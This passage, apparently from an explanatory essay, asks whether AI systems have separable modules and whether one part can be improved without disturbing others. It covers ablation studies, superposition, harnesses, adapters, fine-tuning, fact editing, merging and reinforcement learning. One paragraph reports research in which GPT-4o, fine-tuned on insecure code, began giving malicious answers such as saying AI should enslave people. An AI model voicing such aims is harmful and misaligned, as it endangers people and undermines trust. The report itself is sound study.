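| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning does much to raise the average to 25.9, because it has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore 380 of the 580 same-domain pairings. If each domain counts equally, the average is about 19. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the two kinds of loss was not statistically significant.

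### Is it only the wording?

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, which alone might make them activate the same neurons. Han and colleagues checked this by repeating the analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019 that handles the language tasks but fails the reasoning ones. GPT-2 separated language from everything else but showed no clear division among the three kinds of reasoning. If the wording alone produced the four groups, they should have appeared in GPT-2 too.

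However, GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, so the method had little reasoning to locate. We can't tell from the comparison whether modules made the larger models more capable, or whether greater size and better training produced both the modules and the greater capability. Researchers could learn more by following one large model through its training to see whether the modules appear before or after the abilities do.

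Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the similarity of their wording, but the best of four measures agreed with the domains at only 0.39. However, these measures compared only the questions, and they scored each neuron just before the model answers. Many social tasks have emotion words as answers and arithmetic tasks have numbers, so some of the overlap may come from neurons that help produce a certain kind of word. This is unlikely to explain all of it, since the answers to the formal tasks include numbers, "Yes", "No" and "banana".

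The claim that the models' division matches the brain's is less certain. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of these tasks have not been tested against human brain activity, so they assigned those tasks to brain networks based on what each network generally does.

### How sharp the boundaries are

The separation is sharpest among the few neurons with the highest scores. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across them at the top 0.05 per cent, and 1.4 times at the top 5 per cent. Ablation showed the same trend in Qwen2.5-32B, one of the six models. Disabling the top 0.05 per cent of a task's neurons lowered scores by 15.0 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 1.2 points on tasks in other domains. Disabling the top 5 per cent lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6 points. The models therefore look nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, with strong but incomplete separation.

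The size of the loss also depends on the type of ablation. Replacing neurons' activity with their activity on a different problem removes their contribution, but it also feeds the model misleading information. When Han and colleagues instead set the neurons in Qwen2.5-32B to their average activity, the loss within formal reasoning was 8.0 points instead of 32.9, and the loss within physical reasoning was 1.8 instead of 14.9. Losses within a domain were still larger than losses outside it. But the model kept most of its performance without these neurons, so they are probably only a small part of whatever does the reasoning.

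Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, searched five models with 2 to 8 billion weights for each task's circuit. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that can do the task nearly as well as the full model, even when researchers replace the activity everywhere else. Each circuit had to keep at least 85 per cent of the model's performance. When they built circuits from whole components, the average circuit included about a quarter of the model, far more than the top 0.1 per cent. Building circuits from individual neurons didn't make them much sparser.

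Hanna and colleagues found mixed evidence for modules. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five concerned its use, such as recalling a capital city or keeping track of which object is in which box. The circuits for pairs of form tasks had a median overlap of 15 per cent of their connections, compared with 11 per cent for pairs of one form task and one use task. Every circuit included the feed-forward part of every layer, which the researchers describe as a shared backbone.

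The division was clearer when they ran one task's circuit on another task. A circuit for one form task recovered a median of 11 per cent of the model's performance on another form task. The median was 14 per cent between two use tasks, and 1 or 5 per cent between the two groups, depending on which group the circuit came from. Two circuits can evidently share the few connections that matter most while differing in many others. But even the higher figures are low, so none of these circuits is close to being a general language module.

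### Earlier searches with methods from brain research

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed the method neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They showed models 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, and selected the 1 per cent of units that responded most strongly to real sentences. After they disabled these units, models could no longer sensibly continue "The quick brown fox". Disabling the same number of randomly chosen units did not have this effect. But when they tested for other abilities with similar methods, they found specialised units for reasoning in only three of ten models and for social understanding in four.

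The same research group had less success in a follow-up study, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), which tested 11 language models and 5 vision-language models. They looked for mathematics units by comparing hard sums with easy ones, and for social reasoning units by comparing stories about someone with a false belief with stories about an out-of-date photograph. Disabling the most responsive units hurt the models no more than disabling random ones. On one mathematics test, disabling the least responsive units did the most damage. Disabling the units picked for mathematics also affected social tasks more than disabling the units picked for social reasoning.

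These results conflict with those of Han and colleagues, but the methods differ. Like a brain scan, the search for responsive units shows which units are active during a task, whether or not the task needs them. Attribution patching also estimates each neuron's influence on the answer. Jamaa and colleagues used only ten stories of each type and limited their arithmetic problems to addition and subtraction, so their selection may have missed the relevant units.

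Hanna and colleagues raise a problem with even the positive result for language. Some neurons are up to 20 times as active as others in the same network layer, and models break down on any task when these neurons stop working normally. A search for large differences in activity tends to pick out such neurons. AlKhamissi and colleagues may therefore have disabled neurons that the models need for every task.

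The evidence for sharing is better within grammar. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) searched seven models for the units that respond to 67 features of English syntax, and found that different kinds of grammatical agreement, such as between subject and verb, use the same units. Modules might therefore be narrower than "language" or "reasoning".

### Neurons that serve several purposes

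Ablation can make a neuron seem more specialised than it is. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* how a network can represent more features than it has neurons. A feature is anything the network represents, such as whether a noun is plural. In superposition, each feature has its own pattern of activity across several neurons, and each neuron takes part in several patterns. This works well when only a few features are present at a time.

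Suppose two neurons have to represent three features, and their activity can be positive or negative:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The rest of the network reads how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each neuron's activity by the number in that feature's row, adding the two results and treating a negative total as zero. If only A is present, the reading for A is 1 and the readings for B and C are −0.5, which count as zero. The same is true for B and C, so two neurons can represent three features correctly when only one is present at a time. If A and B are present together, the reading for each is only 0.5.

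If a researcher disables neuron 1, the network can no longer detect A, but it can still tell B from C. If the researcher disables neuron 2 instead, the network still detects A but can't tell B from C. Neuron 1 helps represent all three features, so the researcher would be wrong to conclude from this double dissociation that it is a module for A. Doubling its activity to strengthen A also raises the readings for B and C from 1 to 1.25.

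The low overlap between domains suggests that few of the top neurons Han and colleagues found are important to several domains. Superposition probably matters more in the larger sets of neurons, where overlap and damage to other domains were both greater. These larger sets matter for improvement because ordinary training can adjust every weight in a model, including those of neurons that several domains share.

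### Do experts match human skills?

Some models have a division built in. In a mixture-of-experts model, a network layer has several alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each word or piece of a word to a few of them. This design is mainly for efficiency, since the model uses only some of its weights at each step. None of the six models Han and colleagues studied has experts.

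Ordinary training doesn't reliably make the experts in a mixture-of-experts model specialise by subject, such as chemistry or history. In 2024, Albert Jiang and colleagues at Mistral AI found that the router in Mixtral, which has eight experts in each network layer, used them in much the same way for texts on biology and philosophy. Its choices seemed to depend more on the form of the text. For example, it often sent the word "self" in Python code to the same expert. In the same year, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found clearer specialisation by subject in OLMoE, which has 64 smaller experts in each layer, so the result depends partly on the design.

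Engineers also usually train the router to use all the experts about equally, so that none goes unused. This makes an expert less likely to specialise in a skill the model seldom needs. Experts can take on recognisable roles if developers train them to. Han and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which researchers trained experts to specialise like human brain networks. The model reasoned as well as before and became easier to interpret and steer.

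### Why modules might arise without a designer

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) argued that learning to predict words seemed to produce good grammar but not good reasoning, and that models would need to be modular to use language as people do. It also noted that modules had appeared spontaneously in some other neural networks. Experiments with simulated evolution suggest two reasons this can happen.

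Modules can develop when goals change but still share subproblems. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small networks of logic gates with four inputs, *x*, *y*, *z* and *w*. One goal was to detect when exactly one of *x* and *y* was on **and** exactly one of *z* and *w* was on. Another goal replaced "and" with "or". With a fixed goal, evolution produced networks with tangled connections. When the goal switched every 20 generations, it produced networks with a module for each pair of inputs. Such a network could adapt to each switch by changing only the part that combined the two results.

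The other reason is pressure to limit connections. In 2013, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson evolved networks to recognise patterns on the left and right sides of a simple artificial eye. Networks selected only for performance had tangled connections. When the researchers also penalised connections, modules appeared even though the goal never changed. These networks also adapted faster to new tasks.

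Brains face a similar pressure, because active nerve cells use a lot of energy. Han and colleagues argue that this pressure can't be necessary for specialisation, since language models specialise even though their training doesn't penalise active neurons. But training often includes a mild penalty on large weights, so a penalty on connections may still contribute.

Han and colleagues think modules develop mainly because a model must do many different things to predict text. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, it may have to parse a sentence, infer a motive and work out whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons handled all of these tasks, the calculations could interfere with one another, and learning more about bullets could damage what the model had learned about motives. Text also resembles Kashtan and Alon's changing goals, because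 one passage may require grammar and arithmetic, while the next requires grammar and an understanding of jealousy.

This explanation is plausible, but Han and colleagues did not test it. If it is correct, training favoured an arrangement in which learning about one domain does little harm to another. Unlike the damage from ablation, that would give some reason to expect that the modules can be improved separately.

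### Benchmark scores that rise together

Language models' scores on different tests suggest much less separation. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto analysed the scores of about 100 public models on standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and programming. A single dimension accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in scores. In 2025, Greg Burnham of the research organisation Epoch AI also found one dominant dimension, using newer and harder benchmarks. He nicknamed the second dimension "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were relatively good at tasks that require using software and relatively weak at mathematics and vision.

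A common dimension of this kind doesn't prove that models have a general mechanism, for the same reasons that g doesn't prove that people have one. Language models also differ enormously in how much computation was used to train them. More computation could improve many separate modules at once, just as more expensive cars tend to have both better engines and better upholstery.

Suppose models have ten completely separate modules and each benchmark tests one of them. Let *C* be the logarithm of a model's training compute, with a standard deviation of 1 across models. The score on benchmark *i* is *C* + *e*ᵢ, where *e*ᵢ is an independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. Any two scores then have a correlation of:

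*r* = 1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.8

The largest dimension captures (1 + 9 × 0.8) / 10, or 82 per cent, of the variation across the ten benchmarks. This is very close to the figure that Ruan and his colleagues found, even though these imaginary modules share only the compute that trained them. A single general mechanism that improved with compute could produce the same result. Ruan and his colleagues found that, within a family of similar models, the largest dimension rose steadily with the logarithm of compute.

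Comparing models trained with equal compute would remove the correlations in this example. In practice, some correlations would probably remain even if the modules were separate, because better data and training methods can also improve many abilities at once. A more direct test is to train one model further on a single ability and measure how its other abilities change.

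## Can one part of an AI system be improved without disturbing the rest?

Developers can improve an AI system by changing the software around its model, attaching new components to the model, or training the model itself. Changing the software doesn't alter the model's weights, and neither do many attached components. Training can change weights that several abilities share, so improving one ability may weaken others.

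### Tools, retrieval and memory

A calculator or a search engine is about as separate from a language model as a part can be. If a new one is worse, the developer can put the old one back.

Retrieval, or looking things up in a store of text, is nearly as separate. In 2019 Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues connected a trained language model to a searchable copy of its own training text. Before predicting a word, the system found the most similar passages, checked which word followed each, and adjusted its prediction. With no further training, the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, fell by 2.9 points to 15.79. But in 2024 Shangyi Geng, Wenting Zhao and Alexander Rush found that this method helped mainly with tasks that depend on memory. It did badly on tasks that require combining several facts, even when the lookup found the right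 passages.

Most current agents put retrieved text into the model's input, next to the instructions and notes. The added text can impair the model's other abilities even though its weights don't change. In 2025 Yufeng Du, Minyang Tian and colleagues found that models' performance fell by 13.9 to 85 per cent as inputs grew longer, even when the models could retrieve everything relevant. A larger store of notes may therefore make an agent worse at reasoning unless the scaffold passes on only what the task needs.

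### GPT-6 Astra and its harness

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives a striking recent example of improving a part outside the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, that lets a model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and shortens long conversations by replacing earlier material with a summary (compaction).

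| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The two best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings. At the same setting, changing the harness adds 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 at high effort. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same setting, it also used 49 per cent less text with the Provider Adapter. The weights were the same throughout, so improving a part outside the model can evidently make the whole system much better.

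OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the harness matters so much. In July, OpenAI looked into the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI enabled retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

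OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available. The Standard harness removed that reasoning, which the model had learned to use, and the other harness restored it. This change matched the harness to the model's training, so a model trained to rely on its own written notes might gain much less from it.

The better model also made a large difference. On the non-public games with the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra scored 62.7, so the result doesn't mean that the harness supplied the intelligence. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including journalists at The Next Web, which published it, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which combines the effects of the new model and the new harness. ARC Prize changed two settings at once, so its scores can't separate the effect of retained reasoning from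 that of compaction. It also didn't test whether the new harness helps or harms Astra at anything other than these games, which have fixed rules and clear goals.

ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize said that using a single setup without special settings is the fair way to compare companies' models. That is a good reason to use a common harness, but a model's score also depends partly on how well it suits that harness.

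### Scaffolds on other tasks

Gains as large as Astra's seem to be unusual. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, with a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent with Anthropic's Claude Code. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared pairs of harnesses using the same model and found that the scores were within 5 points of each other in eight of twelve comparisons. It also cites a study in which one harness scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent with a full one, so some apparent differences between harnesses may come from how carefully researchers connected them. Across a large collection of benchmarks, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and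 worst harnesses.

A harness that suits one model may not suit another. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested 66 combinations and found that the ranking of models changed with the harness. Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two benchmarks but not on a third, and OpenAI's Codex never gave GPT its highest score. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found similar reversals within a single benchmark.

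*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether agents follow banking rules. One model was the most compliant of four, at 93.6 per cent, when the harness included a reviewer, but the least compliant, at 82.1 per cent, when it could reach the rules only by searching. Another model scored much the same with every harness. The evidence that harnesses affect models differently was only suggestive (p = 0.07). Better models may depend less on the harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found that higher-scoring models varied less between harnesses on one measure of success (a correlation of −0.73), but not on a measure that counted only tasks with full marks (+0.16).

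A developer can replace the scaffold without changing the model, and some AI systems already rewrite their own scaffolds. But whether a new scaffold improves the system depends partly on the model inside it.

### Attached vision encoders

When developers attach an image encoder to a language model, a smaller component, often called a projector, converts the encoder's output into the same form as the language model's word inputs. In 2023 Haotian Liu and colleagues built LLaVA this way from an existing encoder and language model. They first froze both and trained only the projector, on about 595,000 captioned pictures. They then trained the projector and the language model together on about 158,000 examples of questions and instructions.

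If the language model stays frozen, its abilities with text can't change, because without a picture it performs the same computation as before. Meta used this approach for its Llama 3.2 vision models in 2024. It trained the encoder and new connecting layers but left the language weights unchanged, so that developers could swap the new models in for the text-only ones.

Freezing the language model limits what a combined vision-language model can learn. In a 2023 study of one such model, VILA, Ji Lin and colleagues found that with a frozen language model it could answer questions about pictures reasonably well, but was poor at learning a new visual task from a few examples in its input. Training the language model fixed this but made it worse at text-only tasks. The researchers recovered that loss by mixing ordinary text into the training data, which also improved the results with pictures.

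Another option is to train one network on words and pictures from the start, with no separate encoder. In 2025 Mustafa Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models from scratch to compare the two designs. They found no inherent advantage in a separate encoder, and at smaller sizes the single network did better. But because they trained every model from scratch, the comparison leaves out the main reason to attach an encoder, which is that a developer can reuse two networks that are already trained.

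### Small trainable add-ons

An adapter is a small set of new weights that changes what a frozen model does. The most popular kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021.

Suppose a network layer multiplies its input *x* by a table of weights *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The developer freezes *W* and trains two thin tables: *A*, with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and *B*, with 4,096 rows and 8 columns. The layer's output becomes:

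*y* = *Wx* + *BAx*

Together *A* and *B* have 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many as *W*. Every number in *B* starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before.

Because the original weights are frozen, removing the adapter restores the original model completely. While the adapter is on, though, the term *BAx* can affect the output for any input, including inputs unrelated to the new skill.

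In practice, adapters do limit the side effects. In 2024 Dan Biderman and colleagues taught models programming and mathematics, either with LoRA or by training all the weights. LoRA usually taught the models less, but it preserved more of their other abilities. In 2025 John Schulman and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines found that LoRA could match full training if the training set didn't exceed the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning, even very small adapters matched it. So whether an adapter limits learning depends on how much the model has to learn.

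### Forgetting and spillover

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked answers, which often makes it worse at other things. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Eponon and colleagues attribute it to shared weights, because changing a weight to suit a new task also changes the value that earlier tasks relied on.

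In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights, on a larger model's solutions to mathematics problems. The trained model's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 13.0 to 52.0 per cent. Its score for following instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3, and its programming score fell from 29.7 to 21.9.

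Fine-tuning a model on one task can also change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. On a set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people, while the original model never did. The effect didn't appear when the training requests explained that the insecure code was for a class on security. The training seems to have changed something more general than how the model writes code, such as what kind of character it imitates.

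So even where ablation can tell a model's modules apart, ordinary training may not be able to improve one of them alone.

### Editing single facts

A single fact might seem small enough to change on its own. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced ROME, a method for editing facts in a language model. It finds a part of the network that influences the model's recall of a fact and alters the weights there. In their best-known example, they made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

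The edit was meant to leave unrelated facts alone, but related facts have to change with it. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is also in Italy and no longer near the Louvre. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues tested about 5,000 edits for such consequences and found that existing editing methods often failed to make the related changes. An edit that leaves the rest of a model's knowledge undisturbed can therefore make the model contradict itself.

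Even the edits are less reliable than they first appeared. In 2025 Wanli Yang and colleagues found that editing methods succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time under realistic conditions, compared with 96.8 per cent in earlier tests. The earlier tests had given the model the correct words as it went along, so one wrong word couldn't lead to more. When Yang and colleagues made edits one after another, the methods broke down by the thousandth edit.

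In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that the place where a fact seemed to be stored was a poor guide to where editing it would work best. An experimenter can disrupt a memory at one network layer, yet edit it more effectively at another. This is direct evidence, from a single system, that knowing a component's role in a failure is little help in working out how to improve it.

### Merging separately trained models

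Developers can also fine-tune several copies of a model for different tasks and then combine their weights. In 2022 Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues did this by subtraction and addition. If *θ*₀ is the list of weights in the original model, and *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the lists after training on two tasks, the merged model is:

*θ* = *θ*₀ + *λ*(*θ*₁ − *θ*₀) + *λ*(*θ*₂ − *θ*₀)

The number *λ* sets how much of each change to keep. The merged model kept an average of 98.9 per cent of the separate models' accuracy for pairs of image-recognition tasks, and about 91 per cent for eight tasks at once.

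The copies being merged must start from the same model. In two networks trained from scratch, the twelfth neuron of one might have the same function as the nine-hundredth in the other, so adding up their weights would combine neurons with unrelated functions. Even with a shared starting point, training on two tasks can change the same weight in opposite directions. If one task raises it by 0.3 and the other lowers it by 0.3, the changes cancel out in the merged model.

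Merging works less reliably in language models. In late 2025 Oğuz Kağan Hitit, Leander Girrbach and Zeynep Akata tested six merging methods on four language models, using twelve fine-tuned versions of each. Only the simple addition described above reliably improved on the original model, and newer methods designed to avoid conflicts usually made it worse. Still, merging is good enough for some commercial use. Cohere built its Command A model in 2025 by having separate teams train expert models in different skills, merging them, and training the result further.

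### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for right answers without giving it worked solutions to copy. Huan and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems alone. The model's programming score rose from 29.7 to 40.6, and its score for following instructions stayed about the same, at 70.0. They concluded that gains from reinforcement learning carry over to other fields, whereas supervised fine-tuning often damages a model's abilities in those fields. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), models with three and four billion weights also kept or slightly raised their scores on general reasoning and programming after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

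Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found a less clear-cut pattern. They trained the same Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, then tested them on 18 benchmarks. The table shows some of the scores before and after training.

| Ability (benchmark) | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
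| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Programming (CodeContests) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

The same training made Qwen better at planning but worse at using tools, and had the opposite effects on Gemma. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, its CodeContests score reached 30.2, but its score for following instructions fell further, to 56.7.

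Some of the apparent carry-over may come from the tests. The untrained Qwen model scored 10.7 on the planning benchmark when Huan and colleagues tested it, and 54.3 when Cheng and colleagues did. That gap probably comes from how each group asked the questions or marked the answers. After training, the two scores were almost the same, at 65.4 and 66.1, so much of the larger gain may have come from the model learning to answer in a form that the marking program accepted.

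Cheng and colleagues compared how Qwen solved 240 problems before and after training, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of different strategies per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming problem, the original model used binary search eight times, compared pairs in nested loops six times and used a third method twice. The trained model used binary search every time. Across all the problems, 12.7 per cent of the trained model's attempts used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts.

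An idealised model that Cheng and colleagues analyse suggests why training in one field helps some others and harms the rest. In it, reinforcement learning keeps the strategies that the training problems favour most and removes the others, without changing the relative odds of those that remain. Suppose an AI system facing a planning problem uses algebra 30 per cent of the time, a search through cases 50 per cent and an analogy 20 per cent, and training on mathematics keeps only algebra and search. If only search solves the planning problem, the chance of choosing it rises from 50 per cent to 0.5 / (0.3 + 0.5), or 62.5 per cent. If only the analogy works, the chance of choosing it falls from 20 per cent to zero.

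The improved ability itself can become narrower. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen's chance of solving a problem on the first attempt rose from 15.7 to 33.5 per cent, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90.0 to 83.3 per cent. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, both figures rose.

### Why a better part can make the whole worse

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, summed up the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The paper was about systems that learn to combine many signals, for example to predict whether someone will click on an advertisement. If one signal changes, the best weight for each of the others may change too.

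Parts that developers tune separately can work badly together because each has adjusted to the others' errors. Suppose a delivery company estimates arrival times with two programs. The first always predicts 40 minutes of driving when the drive takes 30. The second adds time for loading, which takes 15 minutes, but engineers trained it to make the total correct, so it has learned to add only 5. The total is the correct 45 minutes. If another team corrects the first program, the second still adds 5, so the estimate drops to 35 minutes and every delivery arrives 10 minutes late.

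Retraining the second program fixes this case. But Sculley and colleagues warned that a chain of models that each correct the one before can reach an "improvement deadlock", in which making any single model more accurate makes the whole system worse.

Improving one part of a system can make another part perform worse, even after the second part is retrained to work with the first. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied a system that a self-driving car might use. One network estimates how far away things are from a pair of camera images, and another uses those estimates to detect cars. They trained a better distance network, which cut the average error on its own test from 1.28 to 1.21. But when they retrained the car detector to work with it, the detector's score fell from 39.91 to 38.75.

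The new network estimated distance more accurately for nearby points but less accurately for distant ones, and most cars are far away. The detector would have scored 68.06 with perfect distance estimates, so better estimates could have helped it a great deal. However, the network could improve on its own test without improving at the distances where most cars are.

Pedestrian detection also got worse in most of the tests, for a different reason. The researchers scored the detector only on pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new distance estimates were better. But they had trained it on pedestrians at every distance, and the distant ones now looked noisier. When they trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, the better distance network raised its score, from 30.53 to 34.20 in one version.

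Sometimes a part is valuable because its errors differ from those of the other parts. Suppose three programs vote on ten photographs. Each gets three wrong, but no two get the same photograph wrong, so the majority is right about all ten. An engineer then improves the first program until it gets only two wrong, but the second program also gets those two wrong. The majority is now wrong about both, so the group's score falls from ten to eight even though the first program's score has risen from seven to eight.

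Taken literally, the Google maxim is too strong. Replacing the calculator that a language model uses doesn't change the historical facts stored in the model, and many of the side effects in Cheng and colleagues' study were small. The maxim describes the inside of a trained model much better than the parts around it.

### Training everything together or keeping the parts separate

One response to parts that fit badly is to train them together, so that each adapts to the others. People who favour this often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that researchers keep building their own ideas about thinking into AI systems, and that general methods of search and learning overtake these systems as computing power grows. A boundary that a designer sets between perception and planning is one such idea. But Sutton's argument is against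 boundaries that people choose in advance, and it leaves open whether a trained system will develop its own modules.

Google's older machine translation system had separately built components for matching phrases, ordering them and making the result fluent. In 2016 Google replaced it with a single neural network trained as a whole. Human raters found about 60 per cent fewer errors on average in the new system's translations of a set of simple sentences. Google changed more than the way it trained the parts, so joint training may not account for all of the improvement. In a more controlled comparison, using the 457 models that Shukor and colleagues trained, the single network did only slightly better.

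Joint training is also often impractical. Wu and colleagues point out that a system may include a model that belongs to another company, or parts that need updating every few hours alongside others that take months to train. One model may also supply input to hundreds of others whose requirements conflict.

The case for separate parts is that engineers can test them one at a time, reuse them and update them easily. Testing is the weakest of these advantages for learned parts. A module in ordinary software has a specification that defines exactly what it must do, so an engineer can check a replacement against it. A trained network rarely has one, and as the distance network showed, it can pass its own test and still not help the system.

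The evidence is better for reusing parts and updating them with little computation. In 2025 Weijia Shi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI built FlexOlmo, a mixture-of-experts model, by training its experts separately on data that different owners might not want to share. Combining the experts with a model trained on public data improved that model's results by an average of 41 per cent. If an owner later withdrew, the developers could remove that owner's expert without retraining the rest. FlexOlmo also did better than an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the combined data with the same amount of computation.

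The FlexOlmo experts worked together because the researchers trained each one alongside the same frozen copy of the public model. Each expert adjusted to that copy, so none had to adjust to another expert's errors. The frozen copy served the same purpose as the buffers in ACT-R, which let a researcher replace one module without changing the others.

This arrangement works only while the shared part stays the same. Apple lets developers add their own adapters to the language model on its phones and computers, but each adapter works with only one version of that model. When Apple improves the model, developers have to retrain their adapters.

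## How much does the whole gain when one part improves?

A car detector got worse when its distance network was improved, but GPT-6 Astra got far better at unfamiliar games with a better harness. When improving a part does help, the gain depends on how much the whole relies on that part and whether strong parts can make up for weak ones.

### Averages that let strong parts make up for weak ones

Let *m*₁ to *m*ₙ again be the qualities of the parts, and give each part a weight, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, with the weights adding up to 1. A weighted power mean combines them like this:

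F = (*w*₁*m*₁ᵖ + *w*₂*m*₂ᵖ + ... + *w*ₙ*m*ₙᵖ)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* sets how much a good part can make up for a poor one. When *p* is 1, F is an ordinary average and the parts can replace each other. For example, if ten people pick apples into one cart, a fast picker makes up for a slow one.

As *p* falls, poor parts lower the result more. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, but it approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. In that limit, if the weights are equal, a 1 per cent improvement to any part helps the whole equally, however good that part already is. At *p* = −1, F is the harmonic mean, which suits jobs where each step has to wait for the one before. As *p* approaches minus infinity, the whole becomes only as good as its weakest part.

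Suppose ten equally weighted parts all start with a quality of 1. The table shows how many times better the whole becomes.

| Rule | One part 10 times better | One part infinitely better | Nine parts 10 times better | All ten 10 times better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 1.9 | No limit | 9.1 | 10 |
| Geometric mean (*p* near 0) | 1.26 | No limit | 7.9 | 10 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 1.10 | 1.11 | 5.3 | 10 |
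| Weakest part decides | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The rules for combining the parts all give the same result when every part improves equally, so the choice of rule matters only when improvement is uneven. If ten parts each improve from 1 to 10, one at a time, the first improvement adds 0.10 to the harmonic mean and the tenth adds 4.74. The parts are complementary under this rule, so the early improvements bring little benefit until nearly all the parts have improved.

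The gain also depends on which part improves. Suppose that nine parts have a quality of 1 and the tenth has a quality of 0.1. Under the harmonic mean, making the weak part ten times better improves the whole by 90 per cent, while making one of the others ten times better improves the whole by 5 per cent.

The harmonic case is the same as Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who warned in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only some of a computer's work. If one step takes a share *s* of a program's running time and becomes *k* times faster, the whole program becomes faster by a factor of:

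1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

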